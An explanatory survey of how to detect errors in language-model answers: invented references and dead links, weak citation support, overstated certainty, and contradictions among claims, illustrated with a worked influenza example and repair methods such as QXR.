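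CiteVal ignores authors, years and journals because correct references often differ from Crossref's records in these details. As a result, it misses some invented references. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, checked the references of 50 survey papers about language models and found 13 that were invented or probably invented. Nine were "chimeric", meaning they combined details of real publications into one that does not exist. For example, one gave the correct identifier of a real paper called Self-Refine but listed invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. Looking up the identifier would seem to confirm this reference. A program that compared author names flagged only two of the nine, and İlter found the others by reading the entries.

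False alarms are a bigger problem in practice. The first version of İlter's paper, from January 2026, reported that 17% of the references could not be traced. In November, İlter replaced that figure with 0.14%. The original program had read the references from PDF files, where lost spaces and stray text made real identifiers look invented. Of the 939 references it had flagged, İlter could match 731 to entries in the papers' bibliographies, and none of those were invented.

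Ready-made tools also raise many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five of them on 104 references, 33 of which were invented or faulty. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, 20, but missed 15 bad references. At RefChecker's rates, a list of 1,000 references, four of them invented, would produce about 500 false alarms. Badalova and Mayr recommend checking every flagged reference by hand.

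### Links that lead nowhere

Chat systems with web search usually cite web addresses instead of full references. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (April 2026), Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch tested whether such links work. They took links from ten commercial systems answering DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Two of the systems were research agents, which search in many steps and write a long report. They also tested 168,021 links from three models answering ExpertQA, a set of questions written by experts in 32 fields.

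If a link failed, the researchers looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy showed that the page had once existed, so they counted the link as invented only if there was no copy.

On DeepResearch Bench, between 5% and 18% of each system's links failed, and between 3% and 13% counted as invented. Google's research agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave 113 links per question and had the highest share of invented links (13.3%). OpenAI's agent gave 41 links per question, and 3.5% were invented. For four other OpenAI models, the archive had no copy of any failed link, which suggests that the models made up the addresses instead of copying them from search results. On ExpertQA, 4.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's links failed, compared with 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's rate in medicine was 17.4%.

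These rates are approximate. Rao and colleagues call their estimates of invented links lower bounds, but they also count a link as invented if it led to a real page that disappeared before the archive copied it, which pushes the estimates up. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of links from the ten systems. The abstract gives 53,090, but the counts in the table add up to 23,269.

To correct bad links, the researchers wrote a short program, urlhealth, that tests a link and labels it working, dead but archived, probably invented, or unclear. A model can run the program on its own links while it writes, then replace the bad ones and test again. On 435 ExpertQA questions, the share of links that were dead or probably invented fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

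Another 10% to 20% of links remained unclear, mostly because websites block automated visitors or charge for access. When the researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser, 11% were dead, so the true share of dead links after correction is probably 1% to 3%. That is still a large improvement for a check that uses so few resources. The check does require a capable model, as GPT-5-nano ran the program but kept proposing links that it had already flagged. The experiment measured only whether links worked, so a replacement page might not support the claim any better than the missing one.

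### Invented references in published papers

Researchers copy some of these references into their own papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which don't require peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

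The audit team searched two large databases for each reference's title and found 95.1% of them. They then used a language model to remove non-academic entries, such as news stories, and correct titles the software had misread. After another search, 1.54% were still missing, and the team looked for these on Google Scholar.

Some of the remaining references were ordinary mistakes or real works that no database lists. To account for these, Zhao and colleagues used the years before ChatGPT as a baseline. The share of untraceable references had been stable until late 2022, so they counted any later increase as invented references. For example, if 1.0% of references were untraceable before and 1.4% afterwards, they would estimate that 0.4% were invented. The method estimates the total but doesn't identify which references are invented.

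By August 2025 the estimated rate of invented references was 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. The figure of 146,932 invented references for 2025 assumes that the trend continued to the end of the year and that ordinary mistakes did not become more common for some other reason. The rate was higher in fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), which is some evidence that language models are responsible. The audit checks only titles, so it misses references that give a real title with the wrong authors.

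Peer review removed few of the invented references. The team compared 2,241 bioRxiv papers that had untraceable references with the published versions of the same papers, and about 85% of the invented references were still there.

An audit published in *The Lancet* found much lower numbers for biomedicine. It identified 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers published between January 2023 and early 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many invented references for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. Badalova and Mayr explain that the *Lancet* team checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number. If the 115 references in the CiteVal test are typical, models seldom supply DOIs, which may explain part of the gap. Both audits found a steep rise. In the *Lancet* data, the share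 of papers with an invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

### Does the source support the claim?

Two measures describe how well citations support an answer. *Citation recall* is the share of an answer's claims that their citations, taken together, fully support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that help support the claim they accompany.

The influenza answer scores 0 on both citation precision and citation recall, because its only citation does not support C7. Suppose the model adds a surveillance report that supports C1, another that supports C2, and a paper on school holidays that is irrelevant to C8. Two of the four citations support their claims, so citation precision is 0.5. Two of the eight claims have a supporting citation, so citation recall is 0.25. A model can raise its precision by citing sources only for claims that are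 easy to support, and an uncited claim lowers recall even if it is true.

Rao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, which found that citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences written by AI search engines. Rao and colleagues also give more recent results for research agents from two benchmarks. Citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94% on DeepResearch Bench, published by Mingxuan Du and colleagues in 2025. The best system scored 65% for citation quality on DRACO, published by Joey Zhong and colleagues in February 2026.

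This does not mean that agents became worse, because the two benchmarks measure different things. DeepResearch Bench pairs each cited statement with its linked page and reports how many of the pages support their statements, which is close to citation precision. DRACO grades a report against criteria written for that question, so its 65% is a share of the available points. The questions and systems also differ. Rao and colleagues add that DeepResearch Bench assumes the linked pages can be opened. If 10% of the links are dead and 90% of the pages that open support their statements, only 81% of all the citations lead to a page that supports the statement.

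In the SciHal 2025 contest, teams received claims from an AI research assistant's answers, each with the reference material meant to support it. In the main task, their programs had to decide whether the reference supported the claim, contradicted it, or left it unverifiable. A harder version had eight labels, including "numeric error" and "misrepresentation". Schopf, Vladika and colleagues (2025) describe the contest and their entry, which won the main task, in *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection*.

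The organisers started with questions users had asked the assistant in five fields, mainly in science and engineering. The assistant answered 500 of them using a collection of over a million abstracts. The organisers then had a language model insert errors into 75% of the claims so that every kind of error would occur. Subject experts labelled the results.

The winning entry, by Schopf and colleagues, scored 0.60 on weighted F1, where a perfect score is 1. For each label, this measure combines how often a program is right when it uses the label and how many of the true cases it finds. The entry took a vote among three small models trained on the contest's data. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model given only instructions, scored 0.49, and GPT-4o scored 0.43. Telling DeepSeek-R1 to split each claim into parts first lowered its score to 0.44, because it rejected whole claims over one unsupported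 detail that the experts had accepted.

A score of 0.60 is better than it looks because the test left out the easy cases, using only claims on which an expert and a language model had at first disagreed. Schopf and colleagues also found nearly identical cases with different labels. When a claim contained information missing from the reference, experts sometimes labelled it "unverifiable" and sometimes "contradiction". Experts could disagree about C7 in the same way. One might call it unverifiable because the paper has no data on adults, and another might call it a misrepresentation because the answer presents a result about contacts as one about transmission. With either label, someone repairing the answer would need to find another source for the claim or rewrite it.

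A checker that reads only the abstract might not learn that the study in C7's paper excluded adults. Current models can read whole papers, but their summaries leave things out. Gemini 2.5 Pro omitted the most of the four models tested in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal*, though it was one of the two that distorted nothing. A summary that omits a study's limitation can make the reader too confident even if it contains no false statements.

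### Does the source support the claim as strongly?

C6, "Cold, dry air causes every winter epidemic", has no citation. Suppose the model cites the laboratory experiments on influenza in cold, dry air. A quick check would pass C6 because the experiments exist and are relevant, but they did not test what causes epidemics outside the laboratory. The evidence would support the claim "In laboratory experiments, influenza spread more easily in cold, dry air, which may contribute to winter epidemics."

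Peters and Chin-Yee checked for overstatement in summaries of 200 abstracts, half from general science journals and half from medical ones, and 100 full medical articles. In one abstract, a procedure for blocked leg arteries "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients with no other surgical options. In DeepSeek's summary, the procedure was "a safe and effective treatment option".

The medical abstracts are the more informative half, because only 20 of the 100 had a general conclusion to begin with, compared with 88 of the others. After a plain request for a summary, 46 of DeepSeek's summaries and 89 of Llama 3.3's had one. A request to avoid inaccuracies backfired with DeepSeek, as it did with ChatGPT-4o, and raised DeepSeek's number to 87. The same request lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's number from 31 to 24. Expert-written summaries of the full articles were not significantly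 more general than the articles, so summarising does not have to broaden a conclusion.

Later studies have tested newer models on related tasks, though none repeats this experiment. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite single sentences from research papers and X-ray reports. GPT-5.4-mini then compared each original with its rewrite, both unlabelled, and judged which sounded more certain. When the models paraphrased a scientific finding, certainty changed in 37.5% of cases for GPT-5.4-nano, 48% for Claude 4.5 and 60% for Gemini 3.1. Rewriting the finding in newspaper style raised these figures to 44%, 75% and 75%.

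Across the rewriting tasks, most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. The effect can build up with repeated paraphrasing. Claude 4.5 made 20% of the medical sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Human raters often disagreed about which sentence sounded more certain, so small differences between models mean little.

The two studies conflict on whether to set a model's temperature, which controls how random its wording is, to zero. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend doing so, which in their tests cut the odds of a general conclusion by 76% compared with a setting of 0.7. Belem and colleagues had their models always choose the most probable next word, which is equivalent, and found more distortion, mainly towards greater certainty. Both results may be right, since Belem and colleagues measured certainty while Peters and Chin-Yee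 measured scope, but a low temperature is clearly not a general fix. Instructions to preserve certainty reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it.

Models may also interpret general statements more broadly than scientists do. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate conclusions such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Laypeople rated these statements as more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did, and the two models rated them higher still. These ratings don't show how models write summaries, but the gap between laypeople and scientists is a reason to keep qualifiers in answers meant for the public.

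Automatic checks of whether evidence supports the strength of a claim are at an early stage. *RIGOURATE* (2026) scores whether the strength and scope of a paper's claims fit its own methods and results, using peer reviews from two machine-learning conferences as a guide. In *CalBrief*, Fu, Kang and Zhao (2026) tested whether models can judge how well a small set of papers supports a conclusion. People labelled the support for 96 conclusions about AI research as moderate or weak. Kimi-K2.6, the best of three models prompted directly, gave the right label for 66 of them, compared with 61 for always answering "moderate".

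Because the margin is so small, a person still has to compare the wording with the source. The first words to check are those that set the scope or certainty, such as "every" and "causes" in C6.

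## Why contradictions between claims are missed

C4 and C5 in the influenza answer give times for the hospital peak that are about seven weeks apart, but they don't look contradictory because C4 doesn't include the date. A reader has to count seven weeks from October 7 to get November 25, then compare that with mid-January in C5.

Even then, a reader must know roughly how long influenza patients stay in hospital to see that the dates conflict. If patients stayed for months, both claims could be true. Checking each claim separately wouldn't reveal the conflict either, because one published forecast might support C4 and another C5.

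### Three claims that cannot all be true

C1, C2 and C3 are about how many people each patient infects. In C1, the number is 2.2 in a population without immunity. Epidemiologists call the number for such a population the basic reproduction number, R₀. If a share p of the population is immune, and immune people have as many contacts as everyone else, each patient infects R = R₀ × (1 − p) others.

C2 sets p at 10%, so R should be 2.2 × 0.9 = 1.98. C3 gives R as 1.4 and rules out anything else that would slow the spread, so nothing in the answer explains the gap. The gap is large enough to matter to a hospital because, in the fifth round of infection, a single first case leads to about 30 new cases if R is 1.98 and about five if R is 1.4.

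Yet any two of the claims are compatible:

- C1 and C2 can both be true if each patient infects 1.98 others.
- C1 and C3 can both be true if 36% of people are immune, because 1.4 / 2.2 is about 0.64.
- C2 and C3 can both be true if the basic number is about 1.56, because 1.4 / 0.9 is about 1.56.

The three claims are therefore a minimal conflicting set, meaning that removing any one of them leaves two that are consistent. The calculation doesn't show which one to remove. All three may come from sound papers, for example if the 2.2 is for a pandemic strain and the 1.4 is for an ordinary season.

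If a splitter drops the condition "immunity the only brake" from C3, the contradiction disappears before anyone has looked for it.

### True claims that add up to a false account

FActScore and most of its successors judge each claim alone. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) showed that a paragraph can pass such a check and still be false. In one example, Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from 2023, wrote a biography of Dick Hanley. Wikipedia covers two men of that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and a man known for American football who died in 1970. The biography merged them into one man who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports each claim separately, so the biography's factual precision is 100%.

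Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that several people in Wikipedia share and had models write a biography for each from five retrieved passages. To score the results they changed FActScore into D-FActScore, which works in three steps:

1. Group the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person.
2. For each group, find the one person in Wikipedia who fits it best.
3. Count a claim as supported only if that person's page supports it.

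FActScore and D-FActScore both divide the number of supported claims by the number of all claims. If a biography seems to describe one man named Hanley, but seven of its claims fit a swimmer and the other three fit a different Hanley, FActScore gives it 10/10. D-FActScore gives it 7/10 because it counts only the claims that fit the swimmer as supported.

Human annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models. Llama scored 94.8% on FActScore but 78.4% on the other measure, and ChatGPT's score fell from 98.3% to 92.1%. Tulu-v2-13b, another open model, fell from 91.9% to 83.2%, so it scored lower than Llama on FActScore but higher on the other measure. Llama's biographies read like the life of one person but drew on an average of 1.7 people. ChatGPT, in a GPT-3.5 version from 2023, usually wrote a separate biography for each person, so it merged people less often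 than the other two models.

The Hanley biography doesn't contradict itself, since a man can be born in 1936 and die in 1970. To catch the error, a checker has to notice that the claims come from pages about different people. The same error could occur in a scientific answer that merges two trials or two strains of a virus, whose names may differ. But D-FActScore detects only mistaken identity. Chiang and Lee point out that it would also pass a sentence that attributes Tokyo's population to the height of Mount Fuji, because the population and the height are both correct.

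The order of claims can mislead in a similar way. "The schools closed and cases began to fall" contains the same two claims as "Cases began to fall and the schools closed", but only the first suggests that closing the schools helped. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a test built from such rearrangements. The researchers took 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books, had GPT-4o-mini split each one into events, shuffled the events, and had the model write a fluent story in the new order. In their illustration, a man is violent, the couple separates, and the woman later goes out with someone else. If the story puts the outing first, it seems to have provoked the violence.

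A checking method then scored the true and false accounts against the original script or book. The result is the chance that a true account gets a higher score than a false one, so guessing would give 50%. FActScore, running on GPT-4o-mini, reached 50.45%. The same model reached 64.23%, the best result among the existing methods, when it compared the whole account with the whole source.

Zheng and colleagues proposed a method of their own, DoveScore, which separates events from descriptions that have no place in time. It checks both kinds and then lowers the score for events in the wrong order:

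DoveScore = α × S_E × S_O + (1 − α) × S_D

Here α is the share of claims that are events, S_E and S_D are the shares of events and descriptions that the source supports, and S_O is the share of event pairs in the right order. Suppose an account has ten events and five descriptions, all true, but 40% of the event pairs are reversed. Its FActScore is 1, and its DoveScore is (2/3 × 1 × 0.6) + (1/3 × 1) = 0.73.

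In the test, DoveScore reached 65.25%, one point more than giving GPT-4o-mini both texts. When only 5% to 15% of the pairs were reversed, it reached 57.87%. The test used small and mid-sized models from 2024 and 2025, so newer models would probably do better when given the whole text. A better model wouldn't help FActScore, because it discards the order before the judging starts.

### Why comparing pairs is not enough

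Checking an answer for contradictions by comparing every claim with every other takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons for N claims, which is 28 for the influenza answer, 435 for 30 claims and 4,950 for 100. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of compatible pairs would also raise about 50 false alarms in an answer of 100 claims.

In the influenza answer, a perfect judge of pairs would find C4 and C5 and pass C1, C2 and C3. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, prove that this can happen with sets of claims of many sizes. For any N of three or more, there is a set of N(N − 1)/2 claims in which every two are compatible although all of them together are impossible. Their proof uses labels on a graph, but patients and virus strains serve just as well:

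1. Take N patients, and suppose that only N − 1 strains are circulating and that each patient has exactly one.
2. For every two patients, claim that they have different strains. This gives N(N − 1)/2 claims.
3. Pick any two of the claims. They involve three or four patients, and two strains are enough to make both true.
4. Now take all the claims. They require N different strains, and there are only N − 1.

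Suppose four patients each carry one of three strains, and an answer claims for each of the six pairs of patients that the two carry different strains. The six claims can't all be true, because four patients would need four strains. Any five of them can be true together, because the two patients in the omitted claim can share a strain. A checker that examined every group of two to five claims would therefore find no contradiction.

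At least three claims are needed for a contradiction in which any two of the claims can still be true together. Let A, B and C each be 0 or 1, and suppose an answer claims that A differs from B, B differs from C, and C differs from A. If A is 1, B must be 0 and C must be 1, so C equals A and the third claim is false. The same happens if A is 0. Any two of the claims can be true together, though. For example, A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1 satisfies the first two.

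A scientific answer could contradict itself in this way about quantities that rise and fall. Suppose it claims that temperature and humidity always move in opposite directions, as do humidity and influenza cases, and temperature and influenza cases. If temperature rises, the first two claims imply that cases rise, but the third implies that they fall.

He and colleagues extend the example to a chain of any length. Each claim states whether the next value is the same as the one before or different, and the last value must equal the first. The claims are consistent only if the number of "different" links is even, a property known as parity. Four such links are consistent and three are not, so switching a single claim between "same" and "different" makes a consistent set inconsistent, or the reverse. He and colleagues cite evidence that transformers, the design behind most language models, have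 trouble learning functions like parity robustly. They add that this doesn't firmly limit what a model can do as a judge.

Checking a long answer part by part can miss joint inconsistencies, just as comparing pairs of claims can. If C1 and C2 are in one paragraph and C3 is in the next, each paragraph is consistent on its own. QXR, the repair method that He and colleagues propose, therefore asks a model about whole groups of claims. Their theorem shows that joint inconsistencies are possible, not that they are common. In one of the paper's test datasets, every planted conflict is between just two claims.

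### Contradictions in long documents

Even a contradiction between two plain statements is easy to miss when they are pages apart. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* includes a test on 24 full cancer research papers. A clinician-scientist in training had found 13 contradictions in these papers and discussed them with the team. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each found one of the 13, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Nano found none.

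The researchers then cut out the passages, tables and figures that contained the contradictions and gave the models only those. GPT-5 found 12 of the 13, Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 and GPT-5 Nano nine. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no results in this part. The paper attributes the earlier misses to the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. That seems unlikely, because all four models have room for at least 128,000 tokens, or pieces of words, and a research paper usually needs far fewer. A likelier reason is that the question about contradictions was one of dozens in a single request, and each model had to decide which statements to compare from the whole paper rather than from a few excerpts.

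Newer models have the same difficulty. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *When Figures Disagree with Text*, used 31 papers in which human reviewers had found a figure or table that conflicted with the text. In one paper, according to the caption, the third of three setups receives text, but the diagram shows a photograph going into it. Six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote 1,445 reviews of the papers and were given no hint that anything was wrong. The reviews mentioned the flawed figure or table 61% of the time, but only 47 reviews (3.3%) were judged to identify the conflict, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 37 of them. Two of the study's authors reread 19 of the 47, and only ten were confirmed by both, so 3.3% is probably too high.

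In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues tested one change at a time. Without hints, 4.3% of the reviews identified the conflict. An instruction to check for contradictions made no real difference. Naming the figure, without saying it was flawed, raised the rate to 20.4%. When a model drew up its own shortlist of figures to check, the rate was 4.8%, and the top three included the flawed figure in only 34% of runs. Choosing what to compare is a large part of the problem, but about four in five reviews still missed the conflict when the figure was named.

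Contradictions in minor details are the hardest to find. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) inserted 1,164 contradictions into 257 papers on AI. They had a model map how the statements in each paper support one another, and counted the steps from each altered statement to the nearest main claim. Automatic reviewers caught the error less often when there were more steps. Inserted errors may be easier to notice than natural ones, since human raters judged that 34% of a sample of 50 didn't flow well with the sentences around them. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) also found that most models detected contradictions better when the conflicting statements were important. For contradictions within a single document, accuracy ranged from 0.6% to 45.6%.

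Models miss contradictions even in short texts, so length alone doesn't explain the problem. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), models answered questions from texts that contained two conflicting answers. With texts of only about 1,000 words, they nearly always gave one answer and didn't mention the other. The prompt had asked for only a name, which gave them little reason to mention a conflict. Removing that request helped, but the models still overlooked a large majority of the conflicts. They could answer the question from one statement without comparing it with the other.

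A model may also report a contradiction but point to the wrong place. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, therefore score detecting an inconsistency and locating it separately, using 891 documents of about 38 sentences each, roughly half of which contain an inconsistent sentence. For example, a model that flags 80% of the faulty documents and picks out the right sentence in 70% of those locates only 56% of the errors. Because a model could find every error by listing every sentence in the document, they also measure how many of the listed sentences are inconsistent.

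### How well people notice

Human readers can't be relied on to catch contradictions. Tan and colleagues cite two psychological studies from the early 1990s, one by José Otero and Walter Kintsch and the other by Arthur Graesser and Cathy McMahen, as evidence that people struggle to notice contradictions in informative texts on unfamiliar subjects. The difficulty is greatest when the contradictory statements are far apart. Someone who asks a model about influenza because they don't know the subject faces the same difficulty.

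Trained readers miss contradictions too. In the 24 cancer papers, the human evaluator found 13 contradictions, and GPT-5 found five others that the evaluator had missed. The papers therefore contained at least 18, and the evaluator found at most 72% of them. GPT-5 found six of the 18 and reported two more that weren't real. Since only one contradiction was on both lists, a person and a model together would catch more than either alone, as long as someone checks what the model reports.

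### What reasoning models can do

The results of one test seem much more encouraging. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) gave models a contradictory list of relations between places on an invented map, such as how far east and north one place lies of another. The models had to work out where one place lies relative to another, or answer that the relations were inconsistent. GPT-4o recognised the contradiction in 15% of 380 samples. Three reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, recognised it far more often: DeepSeek-R1 in 58%, o1-mini in 91% and o4-mini in 99%.

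This is good evidence that some reasoning models can find a joint inconsistency by calculation. The lists had as many relations as places, one more than needed to fix every position, so a contradiction could involve a long chain of relations. If asked whether C1, C2 and C3 can all be true, a current model would very likely answer correctly.

But every list in the test was contradictory, so a model that always answered "inconsistent" would have scored 100%. Lin and colleagues don't report how often the models wrongly called a consistent list inconsistent. The samples may also be less varied than a count of 380 suggests. Twenty places form 380 ordered pairs, so the samples may all be questions about one map.

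Models that can recognise a contradiction in a list can still contradict themselves. In their main experiments, Lin and colleagues had models judge which item came first in every pair from a set, then estimated the share of judgements that would have to be reversed to give a consistent order. For release dates of artworks such as books and films, the share was 14.7% for o4-mini and 4.2% for GPT-4o. In a family tree, where the models had to deduce relations from ten given facts, o4-mini did better, with an error rate of 2.0% compared with GPT-4o's 13.7%. Reasoning helped more when the prompt supplied the facts than when the model had to remember dates, and Lin and colleagues observed models giving different dates for the same event on different occasions.

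GPT-5, a newer reasoning model than o4-mini, missed 12 of the 13 contradictions in the cancer papers at its highest reasoning setting until the researchers isolated the passages. The map test lists all the relevant relations and nothing else, and it requires no outside knowledge. In a paper or a long answer, only a few of the many claims are relevant, and the conflict may depend on something the text doesn't mention, such as the length of a hospital stay.

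### When a conflict is only apparent

C1 and C3 in the influenza answer are compatible, although they are probably the pair that looks most contradictory. Each patient infects 2.2 people in C1 and 1.4 in C3, but C1 is about a population without immunity and C3 is about the start of a real season. A checker that flagged them as contradicting each other would be wrong, even though both are part of a real conflict that includes C2.

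Many apparent contradictions in science disappear once the conditions for each claim are stated. A drug may lower blood pressure at 20 milligrams but have no effect at 2 milligrams. A vaccine may protect young adults better than people over 80, and protect both groups better in the first months than a year later. If a splitter removes the dose, age group or period from such claims, compatible claims become contradictory.

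Models also make such mistakes when they have the full text. One of GPT-5's two false alarms about the cancer papers arose because it overlooked the authors' reasons for choosing a method. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that the numbers in a subgroup didn't add up, then added them up correctly in the same response. GPT-5 Nano raised four false alarms, some about sample sizes and results that were correct.

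Some real conflicts between claims don't justify deleting either one. He and colleagues warn that sources may legitimately disagree, and that removing claims automatically can suppress valid or minority evidence. Two studies that estimate R₀ at 1.3 and 1.8 for the same epidemic can't both be exactly right, but an answer that reports both estimates and names the studies is more useful than one that omits either.

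Even the conflict between C1, C2 and C3 depends on the assumption that immune people have as many contacts as everyone else. People with many contacts are more likely both to catch influenza and to pass it on. If the immune 10% had about 2.3 times as many contacts as the rest, their immunity would cut transmission by about 36%, and all three claims could be true. The answer would have to mention this difference in contacts, because a reader who sees only "10% of people are immune" has no reason to assume it.

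## Finding contradictions and repairing the answer

The simplest way to repair an answer that contradicts itself is to give all its claims to a language model and ask which can be true together. This takes a single call, but the model tends to delete too much. He et al. tried it on sets of 24 to 32 claims from VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset based on edits to Wikipedia. Each set contained two to six planted contradictions, so deleting about four claims would have been enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 removed almost all the contradictions but also 38% of the claims it should have kept.

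The models may have dropped valid claims partly because the prompt required claims that can all be true together, but not as many of them as possible. Another version instructed the models to list the contradictions first and decide which claim to keep from each. On part of the same data, five models given this version still kept only 57% to 91% of the valid claims.

### Comparing claims two at a time

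Comparing every pair of claims shows which two contradict each other. But the number of model calls grows quickly with the length of the answer, and the method misses conflicts that only appear when three or more claims are considered together, such as the one between C1, C2 and C3.

Comparing each claim only with the claims most similar to it takes fewer calls. With five comparisons per claim, an answer of 100 claims needs at most 500 calls instead of 4,950. This would probably pair C4 with C5, since both are about the hospital peak. It could miss conflicts between dissimilar claims, such as "the trial enrolled only men" and "three participants became pregnant".

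A system can also compare pairs of claims to score an answer rather than repair it. *WSI-Agents* (Lyu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several models answer a question about a microscope image of tissue. A language model rates the compatibility of each pair of claims in an answer from 0 to 1, and the average rating is one factor in choosing the best answer.

But an average can stay high even when an answer contradicts itself. The influenza answer would score 27/28, or 0.96, because only one of its 28 pairs is incompatible. An answer of 30 claims with a single flat contradiction would score 0.998. When Lyu and colleagues removed the component that checks for contradictions, their system's average result fell from 0.637 to 0.607, the smallest drop from removing any of its seven components. That component also checks whether each claim has evidence, so the effect of the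 contradiction check alone is unknown.

### Having the model write each sentence again

An early method finds contradictions that are not in the answer at all. Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, have the model write each sentence a second time and compare the two versions. The method has three steps:

1. **Provoke.** A small program breaks the sentence into a subject, a relation and an object, such as "he", "was born" and a date. The model gets the text before the sentence, the subject and the relation, and writes a new sentence that supplies the object.
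2. **Detect.** A language model explains whether the two sentences contradict each other and then answers yes or no.
3. **Remove.** If they do, the model rewrites the original sentence without the conflicting information and keeps the rest.

ChatGPT wrote, for example, that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States, but the second time it gave the year as 1960. According to Wikipedia the year was 1957, so both versions were wrong. The revision removed the date and kept only the statement that Freeman was born in the United States. Annotators found that both sentences were false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, which is a good reason to remove the disputed detail instead of choosing between versions.

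The method goes through the text three times and then deletes any sentence that still produces a contradiction.

Mündler and colleagues tested the method on 360 descriptions of 30 subjects, written by four models from 2023. It led ChatGPT to contradict 17.7% of its own sentences. Across the four models, the rate ranged from 15.7% for GPT-4 to 22.9% for Vicuna-13B, a small open model. With ChatGPT as the detector, the F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and missed contradictions, was about 80%. Revision removed 76% to 90% of the contradictions and kept at least 95% of the informative content. The detector has to be a capable model, though, because Vicuna-13B found only a quarter of the contradictions in ChatGPT's text.

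Annotators could not resolve 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions using Wikipedia or a web search. A checker that relies on searching could at best have labelled these claims unsupported, whereas the contradiction shows that at least one of the conflicting claims is false. But detecting the contradictions in a description took 79 times as many tokens as writing it, at a cost of 4 cents at the time, and removing them took 90 times as many, at a cost of 5 cents.

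The 17.7% is the share of sentences that contradict an alternative the model wrote for the same place in the text. A reader sees only one of the two, so the figure doesn't measure how often sentences within a text contradict each other. In the influenza answer, the model would rewrite C4 starting from the words "Hospital cases will peak". If it gave ten weeks instead of seven, the method would remove the timing.

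The method would never compare C4 and C5 directly. It might still detect their conflict, because C4 is in the model's context when it writes C5 again, and the model may work out that the peak falls in late November. But that would be luck, and Mündler and colleagues leave contradictions between different places in a text to future work. The method also misses any error that the model repeats every time.

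### Searching for the claims that conflict

QXR, the method proposed by He and colleagues, searches a finished set of claims for conflicts, including conflicts among three or more claims. It uses a language model as a judge, which labels a list of statements only as consistent or inconsistent. QXR locates the conflict by testing different parts of the list.

Checking each half of the list separately could miss a conflict between the halves, so QXR uses QuickXplain, an algorithm Ulrich Junker published in 2004 for finding conflicting requirements. QuickXplain keeps one half of the list intact while it narrows the other half down to the claims necessary for the conflict. It then keeps those claims and narrows down the half it had kept intact.

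With a judge that makes no mistakes, QXR would repair the influenza answer like this:

1. All eight claims together are inconsistent, but C5 to C8 are consistent. Every conflict must therefore involve at least one of C1 to C4.
2. C3 to C8 are inconsistent, so there is a conflict without C1 and C2, and QXR sets those two aside.
3. C4 to C8 are still inconsistent, so QXR sets C3 aside too. The conflict needs C4, because C5 to C8 were consistent without it.
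4. QXR keeps C4 and narrows down the other half. C4 is consistent with C6, C7 and C8, so the conflict needs C5. C4 and C5 are inconsistent by themselves, which makes them a minimal conflicting set.
5. QXR deletes one of the two, say C5, and asks about the remaining seven claims. They are still inconsistent.
6. A second search finds that C1, C2 and C3 are inconsistent together and that removing any one of them solves the problem.
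7. QXR deletes one of these three, say C3. The remaining six claims are consistent, so it stops.

This takes 18 different questions if QXR reuses answers it already has. Comparing all pairs would take 28 questions and would miss the second conflict.

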